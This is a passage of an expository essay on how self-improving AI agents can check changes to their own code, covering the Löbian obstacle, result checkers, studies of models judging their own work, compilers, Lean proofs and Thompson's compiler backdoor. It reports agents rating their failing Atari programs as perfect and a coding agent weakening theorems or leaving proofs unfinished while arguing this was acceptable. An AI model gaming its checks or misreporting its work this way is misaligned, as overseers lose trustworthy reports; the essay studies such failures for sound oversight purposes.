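Another option is to reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and refines it over time. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. The algorithm is a "logical inductor" if, very roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits. Such an algorithm learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, says that logical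 inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning.

Here the agent gives up any guarantee about a particular verdict. The criterion concerns the long run, and someone could set the prices for the first million days arbitrarily without violating it, so it offers little reassurance to an agent that has to decide today whether to adopt a change.

Probabilities don't remove every difficulty either. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, but note that he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. They sketch some basic results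 of that kind.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the agent believe its logic is sound and hold that belief outside the logic, as its designers do. The post argues that an agent must already believe this to act on any of its own proofs, and that the belief extends to proofs in the same logic from any other agent. This seems right as a description of how mathematicians trust ZFC, but it assumes soundness rather than proving it. The button argument also still applies, because it requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, whatever the source of that trust. The agent would therefore still need some rule to stop it procrastinating.

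### Why "an agent cannot judge its own core" doesn't follow

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Anyone who reads the few lines of the original, strict edit tool can prove that it never edits a file without an exact match, because the only instruction that writes to the file comes after the check for a match. The theorem's hard cases are programs like the one with *M* inside it. An agent that wants its change approved has no reason to write such a program and can choose code that is easy to reason about.

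Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem depends on functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its life. For example, it is decidable whether an edit tool behaves properly, within ten seconds, on every file of up to a megabyte. Decidability alone doesn't help much, because there are far too many such files to test, but a short proof can cover them all without testing each one.

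Even for programs in general, Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always gives a definite answer and is always right. A conservative checker answers "safe" when it can show that the program has the property, and "unknown" otherwise. For edit tools, it might approve only programs in which a test for exactly one match directly guards every write. It would reject a correct tool that reached the same result by a roundabout route, but it wouldn't approve the guessing tool. An adoption gate that treats "unknown" as a rejection will reject some correct programs, which is less harmful here than accepting a faulty one. A checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong either, so a checker's usefulness depends on how often it can answer "safe". Engineers routinely run analysers based on this idea on programs of several million lines, mostly to look for specific faults such as writes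 beyond the end of a buffer.

Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit a theory's ability to prove that everything it proves is true, but most questions about an agent's core code don't depend on that. ZFC can prove that a loop stops after 100 steps, or that an edit tool changes only the lines it is meant to change. It can even prove that a given proof-checking program accepts only valid ZFC proofs. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that every statement with a valid ZFC proof is true. Verified compilers and proof kernels rely on claims of the provable kind, and their users take the underlying logic on trust.

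The Löbian obstacle therefore applies when an agent adopts a successor based on a proof, and the successor will also act on proofs, using a theory at least as strong as the agent's own. Current coding agents adopt changes based on test results and model judgements rather than proofs. Critics of the research have also pointed out that undecidability is rarely a problem when people prove things about real programs.

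One reply to the critics is that small risks add up. If each adopted change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the probability of at least one such fault in 1,000 changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An agent that will rewrite itself many times therefore needs a level of confidence in each step that informal review may not provide, and proof is the obvious way to get it. This is a good reason to study the obstacle, but it doesn't show that an agent's judgement of one change is worthless.

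### Checking a result instead of the code

It is often possible to find out whether a program gave the right answer without knowing whether the program is correct. Someone who distrusts a sorting program can confirm that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, turned this into a general theory. Let *P* be a program that is supposed to compute a function *f*. A checker for *f* receives *P* and an input *x*, may run *P* on other inputs as well, and satisfies two conditions:

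- if *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability;
- if *P*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), the checker rejects with high probability.

If *P* is right about *x* but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also run substantially faster than *P*, not counting the time *P* takes when the checker calls it, which rules out using a second copy of *P* as the checker. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, contrasts checking with formal verification, which establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs. Another summary on Grantome describes checking as a compromise between verification, which is hard, and testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

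A checker can use a suspect program to test that program's own answer without assuming the program is correct. Suppose *P* decides whether two networks have the same structure, ignoring the labels on their nodes, and it outputs that networks *G* and *H* differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose *G* or *H*, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and runs *P* to compare the result with *G*. If *G* and *H* do differ, a correct program outputs "same" when the coin chose *G* and "different" when it chose *H*. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network gives no clue about the coin toss, so *P* fails the test half the time. The chance that a wrong answer passes 20 such tests is about one in a million.

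Rūsiņš Freivalds devised an even simpler test, for matrix products. Suppose a program claims that the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The schoolbook way to confirm this takes about *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test picks a vector *r* at random, with each entry 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares

*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

This takes only three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If *C* is wrong, then *D* = *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The *i*th entry of *Dr* is *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ can make the total zero. So a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2.

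For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The true product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the program returns 9 instead of 8. The check misses the error if *r* is (0, 0) or (1, 0), because the faulty column is then multiplied by zero. If *r* is (0, 1), the left side is (4, 8) and the right side is (4, 9), so the check catches the error, as it also does if *r* is (1, 1). Each round uses a new random vector, so the chance that a wrong product passes 20 rounds is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, all 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while recomputing the product takes a billion.

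Unlike repeated reviews by the same model, these rounds are independent, because the randomness comes from the checker and not from the program under test. The guarantee disappears if the program can predict *r*, since it could then return a wrong matrix that passes. An agent that checks its own work this way therefore mustn't control the random numbers.

The same approach works for the edit tool without any randomness. A short separate program can keep the original file, count how often the requested text occurs in it, make the replacement itself if the text occurs exactly once, and compare the result with the tool's output. It would reject the misplaced timeout regardless of how the new tool works internally. But it enforces the old specification, so it would also reject harmless edits where the agent's only mistake was a space.

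Checking one result also doesn't show that the next will be correct. A proof about the code covers every future run, but a checker has to examine each run as it happens, so it must stay in place after the code is adopted, where later changes can't alter it. Much of what core code does has no known checker of this kind. No quick calculation reveals whether a context routine chose the right files to show the model, or whether a set of instructions will lead to better patches next week.

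## How well AI agents judge their own code in practice

Where no quick checker exists, the agent's own opinion is often the easiest verdict to get on its core code. That opinion draws on three abilities: spotting that code is wrong, locating the fault and repairing it. The agent whose edit tool changed the wrong timeout could fail at any of them. It might not notice that tests still stop after 30 seconds. It might notice, but blame the test runner and rewrite a working component. Or it might trace the fault to the edit tool and write a fix that rejects good edits. An agent needs only the first ability to reject a bad change, but all three to replace it with a better one.

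### Early studies

In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models of its time to review their answers to reasoning questions without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy tended to fall because the models also changed correct answers to wrong ones. Some earlier experiments had reported gains, but they used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, so the models didn't have to judge whether their own answers were right.

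In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues used tests to detect faulty programs. When a program failed, the model explained the failure and wrote a new version. Generating more programs from scratch with the same amount of compute often worked about as well. Repairs improved when a stronger model or a human programmer wrote the explanation, which suggests that the models were limited by their ability to locate the fault.

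*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored their own summaries above summaries that people considered equally good, and that training a model to recognise its own text strengthened the preference. The study used summaries, so it doesn't measure how models rate their own code.

A more recent experiment on BIRD, a benchmark of questions that a model answers by writing database queries, also shows the gap between spotting and repairing faults. The database returns an error when a query can't run, so the model doesn't have to spot that kind of fault. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), self-correction cut the number of queries that wouldn't run from 116 to 24 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point, or about 20 of the 1,534 questions.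 Most of the repaired queries probably still gave the wrong answer, which a database doesn't report as an error.

### The same error in two places

A model that misses an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, after the question "What is 1 + 1?", the statement that the answer is 3 might appear as the user's claim or as something the model had just written. Tsui then calculated

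blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A score of 0 means it makes no difference where the error appears. A score of 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it can correct the same error in a user's message.

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which are almost all polished answers and rarely show anyone catching a mistake halfway through.

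Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of the planted errors with its reasoning mode off and 89.4 per cent with it on. The 64.5 per cent figure therefore shouldn't be used to describe an agent that runs on a reasoning model.

The benchmark is mostly mathematics. Every planted answer is wrong, so the scores don't measure how often a model would doubt a correct one. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these. They may have been unable to recognise the rest, whatever the source. Moving an agent's code into a fresh conversation may therefore help less than the results on planted errors suggest.

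### Judging code without running it

Several studies from 2026 measured how well models judge code by reading it. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) checked models' verdicts on whether programs were correct against test results. GPT-4.1-mini accepted 23 per cent of the faulty programs and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. The best small open model without extra training, Qwen Coder 3B, accepted 36 per cent and rejected 22 per cent. After further training, the small models caught more faulty programs but also rejected more correct ones.

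Other judges are much too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether code met its stated requirements. They rejected a substantial share of correct programs, and the problem became severe when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. When one model had to explain its decision, it accepted no faulty programs on two of the three benchmarks, but partly by rejecting more correct code. Rejecting correct code is the safer error when the judge only decides whether to adopt a change. It does more harm when the agent acts on its own criticism, because the agent may then try to fix code that already worked.

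Some faults are hard to recognise just by reading the code. *Delulu* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, on pairs of code completions, one genuine and one containing an invention such as a package that doesn't exist. A model got credit only if it accepted the genuine completion and rejected the other. On import statements, which name the packages a program uses, every model scored below 56 per cent. The researchers hadn't yet run the code to confirm the labels, and some of the supposed inventions may have been valid, so the scores could understate the models' ability. Even so, trying to install a package reveals more about whether it exists than reading the code does.

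Rejections can be more informative than approvals. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 72.9 per cent of 1,515 BIRD questions correctly. Of the answers that passed a confidence check, 77.9 per cent were correct, only five points better. When a model judge found that a query didn't match the question's intent, the answer was correct only 32.5 per cent of the time. This fits the earlier argument that a lenient judge's objections keep most of their value as evidence.

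### Self-grades that shape later work

A wrong verdict does more damage when an agent stores it and relies on it later. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 1,534 BIRD questions. After each question, the agent graded its own query as right or wrong without seeing the reference answer, then stored the query with the grade. It planned each new answer using the four most similar past cases and their grades.

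The agent approved 90 per cent of its correct queries but also 76 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval multiplied the odds that a query was correct by only 0.90 / 0.76, or about 1.2. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on programs gives 0.84 / 0.23, or about 3.7, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. About 54 per cent of all the agent's queries were correct, compared with about 58 per cent of those it approved.

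These examples affected later answers. The agent's error rate was 32 per cent when none of the retrieved cases were wrong but trusted, and 61 per cent when all of them were. The link held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, so hard questions retrieving worse examples doesn't fully explain it. Asadolahi and colleagues estimate that without this effect, 28 per cent of the trusted cases would be wrong instead of 42 per cent.

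A remedy called LUCID changed only the stored grades, not the agent. It marked a case as untrustworthy if the query failed, timed out or gave different results when run twice. It did the same if the query returned nothing for a question that should have an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an old case. None of these checks uses a model's judgment or the reference answer.

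LUCID missed many bad cases, but 90 per cent of the cases it marked were wrong. Suppose that demoting a bad case brings an average gain *g* and demoting a good one an average loss *h*. Demotion then helps whenever the share of marked cases that are wrong exceeds

*h* / (*g* + *h*),

which is one half if the gain and loss are equal. How many bad cases the method misses affects the size of the benefit, but not whether there is one.

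Averaged over two orderings of the questions, accuracy rose from 54.0 per cent with the agent's own grades in memory to 56.9 per cent with corrected grades. The gain was 1.9 percentage points in one ordering and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The agent scored 52.4 per cent without memory, so even the badly graded memory was slightly better than none.

These small differences are less reliable because BIRD's answer key contains errors. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), an AI agent flagged 274 of the 498 examples in a smaller version of BIRD as incorrect. It may have flagged some by mistake, but it found 138 of 161 errors that human experts had reported.

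Using another model as the grader was much less useful. In a separate test with factual questions, GPT-5.4 approved 41 per cent of its own wrong answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 per cent of its own. Asadolahi and colleagues also had three GPT-5.4 models regrade Haiku's answers. These stronger judges shared much of Haiku's bias, but a checker that looked up outside evidence did not.

### Agents that write both the program and its tests

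*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent repeatedly rewrites both a program and the tests that judge it. The programs played five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model read the current program, its tests and their results, then submitted a new program and new tests. The researchers separately measured each final program over 30 complete playthroughs that the agent never saw, with altered controls that might, for instance, repeat the previous action.

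Seven models each wrote a program for each of the five games, making 35 programs. With no outside check, the models' final scores for their own programs were all at least 0.70 out of 1. Yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play in the hidden games. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score on all five games, but its Pong program lost by the maximum margin and its Seaquest program scored no points.

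Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then destroyed it. In one run of the game Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Close to 100 per cent of its self-tests passed throughout, so they did not reveal the drops in score.

Guo and colleagues then added an audit called SEAL, which runs the old and new programs on a fixed set of hidden games. If *b* is the old program's score, *c* is the new one's and *δ* is a small allowance, the audit accepts the new program when

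*c* ≥ *b* − *δ*.

If the audit rejects a change, the old program and its tests stay in place. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its change. The final measurement uses different games, so a program can't do well merely by being tuned to the audit.

The table shows average final scores on Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5. The "own tests" column gives the scores for a gate that also restores the old version after a rejection but relies on the agent's own tests.

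| Model | Self-score, no gate | Hidden score, no gate | Hidden score, own tests | Hidden score, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

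All six models did better with the audit, although each figure averages only three runs, and some of those runs varied widely. Two stricter rules for the agent's own tests didn't help reliably. One allowed the agent only to strengthen its tests, but harder tests can still check the wrong situations. The other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of the six models scored lower than they did with no gate.

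Five of the six models did worse when the researchers revealed the audit's scores after rejections than when the scores stayed secret. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

In three other games, the audit improved 9 of 12 results, left 2 unchanged and slightly lowered 1. The audit can also lead to the wrong choice. In one run, the accepted program scored higher in the audit (14.2 against 12.7) but lower in the final measurement (13.8 against 17.6).

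The paper also derives a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the gate's rate of false rejection and β its rate of false acceptance. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV measures how differently the evidence behaves for harmful and harmless changes. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Suppose the only evidence is a test that passes 98 per cent of harmless changes and 95 per cent of harmful ones. TV is then 0.03, so the two error rates must add up to at least 97 per cent. The agent can reject nearly everything or accept nearly everything, but it can't make both errors rare by thinking harder about the result. When the agent's tests do separate good changes from bad ones, the limit is much less severe.

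These experiments are the most direct evidence here against letting an agent approve its own changes. Part of the gap comes from missing information rather than poor judgement, because the agents couldn't see or test for the altered controls. An agent that rewrites its core code faces a similar problem, since it can't see future tasks either. The Atari programs also weren't the agents' core code, so a bad rewrite didn't make the model worse at writing the next one.

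### Sound criticism and poor repairs

An agent can recognise that its work is inadequate and still fail to improve it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for model use plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

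The agents did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. They could also use a second instance of the model as a reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and many of its objections matched those of the human reviewers. For example, one agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal would work. Both the human expert and the model reviewer objected that the conclusion didn't follow.

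The agents responded to the reviewer's objections mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to redesign their experiments. The reviewer had listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. A run on one of the questions with a different agent program and GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

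In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, spotting problems worked better than fixing them, but the results don't show how good the reviewer was. The study covered only two papers, and both deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. Reviewing research differs from reviewing code, though an agent that plans changes to its own design has to do some of both.

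### The case for self-judgement

Checking a program is often easier than writing one, because a reviewer needs to find only one input on which it fails, while the programmer has to handle every input. If models are better critics than authors, an agent could use its own criticism to improve on its first attempt. The research-paper experiment fits this pattern. But checking is easier only if the judge has something suitable to check against. The Atari agents could easily run their tests, but they couldn't tell from the results how the programs would do in the hidden games.

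Newer models also catch more of their own errors, so some of the pessimistic results are out of date. The early studies of self-correction, self-repair and self-preference used models from 2024 or earlier, and Tsui's 64.5 per cent applies to models without a reasoning mode. These figures should not count against a current reasoning model unless someone repeats the test on one. However, newer models still make serious errors of judgement. GPT-5.4 approved 41 per cent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.5 gave itself perfect scores on games it was losing, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol made revisions that failed. These models may not represent their successors either, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further experiments with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

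A fresh instance of the model can review a change without reading the author's reasoning, so it isn't drawn into defending that reasoning. Tsui's results with planted errors support this, as do the results from the reviewer that saw only the finished paper. But a fresh instance has the same training, so it is likely to share errors that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

The Atari experiments also include one result that favours self-judgement. In a smaller comparison on Breakout, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each kind of gate. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the agent's own tests and 15.4 with the hidden audit, so the agent's own tests gave about four-fifths of the audit's benefit. Much of that benefit came from keeping a good version once the agent had found it. In the larger experiment, the agent's own tests were a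 much less reliable gate, and three of the five models that finished did worse with them than with no gate.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) make the more ambitious argument in *Position* that lasting self-improvement requires an agent to evaluate its own learning. People usually design the loop that decides what an agent practises, how it learns and what counts as progress. Liu and van der Schaar expect such a fixed loop to fail because it may not suit new kinds of tasks and may stop being useful as the agent grows more capable. Their examples include Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its own skills and chooses its next tasks. It outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by experts.

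The argument is persuasive about choosing what to learn, because an outside audit can reject a bad change but can't identify the next one to try, and a fixed set of hidden games wouldn't measure performance on a new kind of work. It is less persuasive about deciding which changes to adopt. Voyager's success shows that an agent can choose useful exercises, but it doesn't show that an agent can tell whether a rewrite of its core code has made it worse. Liu and van der Schaar themselves want people and agents to share these responsibilities, with oversight that develops as the agent does. SEAL already has a simple division of this kind, in which the agent writes its own tests and uses them to decide what to try, but can't use them to overrule the audit.

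## Compilers, type checkers and proof checkers

A compiler is one of the least resource-intensive outside checks available to an agent that rewrites its own code. It translates programs into a form that a machine can run and rejects those that break the rules of their language. The language's designers wrote those rules, and the compiler applies them regardless of how confident the agent is.

### What acceptance establishes

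A compiler first checks that the text is well-formed, for example that every bracket has a partner. It then works out what each name refers to. If the language has types, it checks that the code uses each value as its type allows, and rejects code that passes a number to a function that needs a file name. Finally, it generates the output and links it with the libraries the program needs. A change that passes all these steps builds, which matters for core code because an agent that doesn't build can't run or repair itself.

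None of these steps tests whether the program does its job. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* explains that compilers translate a program faithfully but don't try to prove it correct. Its example is a C function that adds 1 to an integer. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated it into the same Python function, which Python accepts. But C integers have a fixed size, and adding 1 to the largest one has no defined result, whereas Python returns a larger integer. Whether the difference matters depends on what the original programmer relied on, and neither program contains that information.

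The compiler accepts the edit tool that guesses. The new version takes a file and two strings and returns either edited text or an error, as the old one did, and it calls only functions that exist. The compiler would also accept a version that replaced the last match, or one that returned an empty file.

A rejection is more informative than an acceptance, since code that doesn't build is useless as it stands. But type checkers reject some programs that would run without errors, because Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer.

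### Python code and prompts

Acceptance by the compiler is even weaker evidence of correctness for an agent written in Python, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Python translates source code into an intermediate form before running it, but this step checks little beyond syntax. If an agent misspells a function's name in the branch that handles timeouts, Python loads the file without an error and fails only when a timeout occurs.

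Python doesn't enforce its optional type annotations, but tools such as mypy and Pyright compare them with the code and would usually catch the misspelt name. These tools leave large gaps on purpose so that people can add types to old programs gradually. A value labelled `Any` escapes most checks, mypy has traditionally skipped the bodies of functions that have no annotations, and a short comment can silence an error on any line. An agent can use any of these exemptions to get a clean report, so an adoption gate that relies on a type checker should also check for new ones.

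Trail of Bits describes a faulty repair to Vendetect, its Python tool for detecting copied code. After a user's run crashed, Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, and rewrote it as a loop. The crash disappeared, but Vendetect then reported no matches. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that treats such names as identical. A type checker would probably have accepted the rewrite, because an empty list of matches has the same type as a full one.

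A compiler cannot check whether the instructions in an agent's prompts or stored notes are good. Python treats a prompt as a string, so it accepts a prompt that tells the agent to submit its work before running the tests. When AT-AT changed OpenCode's English tool descriptions, for instance, rebuilding the agent could not have shown whether the new wording helped.

### Stronger static guarantees

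A static check examines code without running it. Some static checks establish much more than an ordinary compiler does.

Type soundness is a theorem about a whole language, stating that if the type checker gives an expression *e* the type τ, then running *e* will produce a value of type τ, stop with an error that the language permits, or continue forever. The program will never, for example, treat a number as a list. The usual proof shows that a well-typed program that hasn't finished can always take another step, and that each step leaves it well-typed. C lacks this property because its programs can reinterpret one kind of data as another, and the Python tools lose it by allowing `Any`. Where the theorem holds, it guarantees that anything the edit tool returns is text, but the text may still be wrong.

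Programmers can make types more informative. Suppose the edit tool labelled each result as an exact match, an approximate match or no match. Compilers for languages such as Rust can reject code that calls the tool without handling all three cases, so somebody would have to decide what to do about an approximate match. But the agent that proposed the guessing tool also chose its types, and it had the tool report a plain success.

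A contract states what must be true when a function starts and when it finishes. Let *f* be the file, *o* the old text and *n* the new text. A contract for the original edit tool is:

if *o* occurs exactly once in *f*, so that *f* = *a* *o* *b*, the new file is *a* *n* *b*;
otherwise, the tool returns an error and *f* stays the same.

A program can check this contract on every call, as in the language Eiffel, but this catches a violation only when it happens. Tools such as Dafny try to prove in advance that the code meets its contract on every input. The guessing tool fails both checks. It breaks the second line of the contract when it edits the timeout file, so no valid proof can exist.

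Dafny searches for most of the proof automatically, but may fail to verify correct code. Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL4 can handle almost any property that someone can express mathematically, but a person or an agent usually has to construct the proof.

### Untrusted proofs and the specification

Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, an agent may search for a proof however it likes, including by guessing. The search must produce a proof written out in primitive steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. A bad search wastes time, but a correct kernel won't accept a false theorem. The check therefore doesn't depend on the agent's reliability, as long as the agent can't change the kernel.

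A small kernel is also easier to rewrite from scratch. Slides from Lean (2026) list a reference kernel in C++ and independent ones in Rust and Lean, so anyone who doubts one kernel can run the proof through another. Such doubts can be justified. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof appear as checked.

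If the kernel works, everything depends on what the theorem states. The Lean slides describe an AI that converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

for all data *d* within a size limit. No set of tests could cover every such input. But a "compressor" that merely copied its input, paired with a "decompressor" that copied it back, would also satisfy this equation. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other programs. The AI's version also passed a test suite, which can cover some of what the theorem omits.

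Proofs about source code also don't cover the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running a verified zlib 105 million times on generated inputs. The testing found no memory errors in the library's own code. It found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of which was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the allotted memory) in Lean's runtime system.

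Weak specifications for the edit tool are just as easy to write. The guessing tool satisfies the sensible-sounding specification "If the tool reports success, the new text is in the file." The specification "The tool never changes a file without an exact match" excludes the guessing tool, but a tool that refuses every edit satisfies it. The two-line contract excludes both tools. No proof can show whether that contract is too strict about stray spaces, so the tool's users have to judge that.

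An agent can also make a proof easier by changing the theorem. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it wrote a compiler and proofs that the compiler was correct. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and argued that this was acceptable. Lean marks unfinished proofs, so a program can find them. A weakened theorem is harder to notice because its proof is valid. A system that uses proofs to decide whether to adopt an agent's code should therefore keep its own copy of the theorem and the permitted axioms, and compare them with what the agent submits.

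### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Compilers and kernels are themselves programs built by other compilers. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can contain malicious code that doesn't appear in its source. He first changed a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the compiled program accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this change. He then added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes into its output when it compiled its own source code.

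Thompson compiled this source once, installed the resulting executable, and could then delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler produced another corrupted compiler whenever someone used it to compile the clean source. The login program stayed compromised with "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code.

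The fault in the guessing edit tool could also survive an attempted repair, because the agent would make the repair with that tool, but the fault would at least be visible in the source.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for Thompson's attack. Suppose that *C* is the compiler executable, *s* is its supposed source code, and *C* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with itself. The test needs a second compiler *T* and has three steps:

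1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *C*₁.
2. Compile *s* with *C*₁ to get *C*₂.
3. Compare *C*₂ with *C*, bit for bit.

*C*₁ will probably look nothing like *C*, because *T* generates different instructions. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they do the same thing, so they should produce identical files when they compile *s*. If *C* is corrupted in Thompson's way, it contains hidden code that *C*₂ lacks, so the two files don't match.

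The test assumes that *T* interprets the language of *s* correctly and that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. It also assumes that *T*, the computers and the comparison program contain nothing malicious that would affect the result. *T* can be slow, or too limited for everyday use. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so people still need to read the source to check whether it is harmless. Wheeler demonstrated the method on Lisp compilers and on two C compilers, the small tcc and the widely used GCC.

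Wheeler argues that a second compiler is still useful against Thompson's attack, even though the programmers Knight and Leveson studied made similar mistakes on hard inputs. The attack requires an elaborate, deliberate change, which he says is very unlikely to appear in two unrelated compilers by chance. Both compilers could still contain the same ordinary bug, and the test might miss it.

The method is better suited to the compiler and the kernel that check a self-improving agent's changes than to the agent itself. Having a different model rebuild the agent can't certify it, because two models given the same instructions will almost never write identical code.

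### Random tests of C compilers

Most compiler faults are ordinary bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, looked for them with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program needed a single possible meaning, so Csmith avoided the 191 kinds of operation whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined and 52 others whose behaviour compilers may choose. Every program printed a number summarising its final state. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

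"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that compared 1 with 255, so the function gave 1 as the larger number.

Yang and colleagues never saw unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. They suggest that this is because most bugs occur in stages that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ widely. Two unrelated compilers are therefore much closer to independent checks than Knight and Leveson's student programs were. But both compilers would faithfully translate the guessing edit tool, so using two protects only against faults in the compilers themselves.

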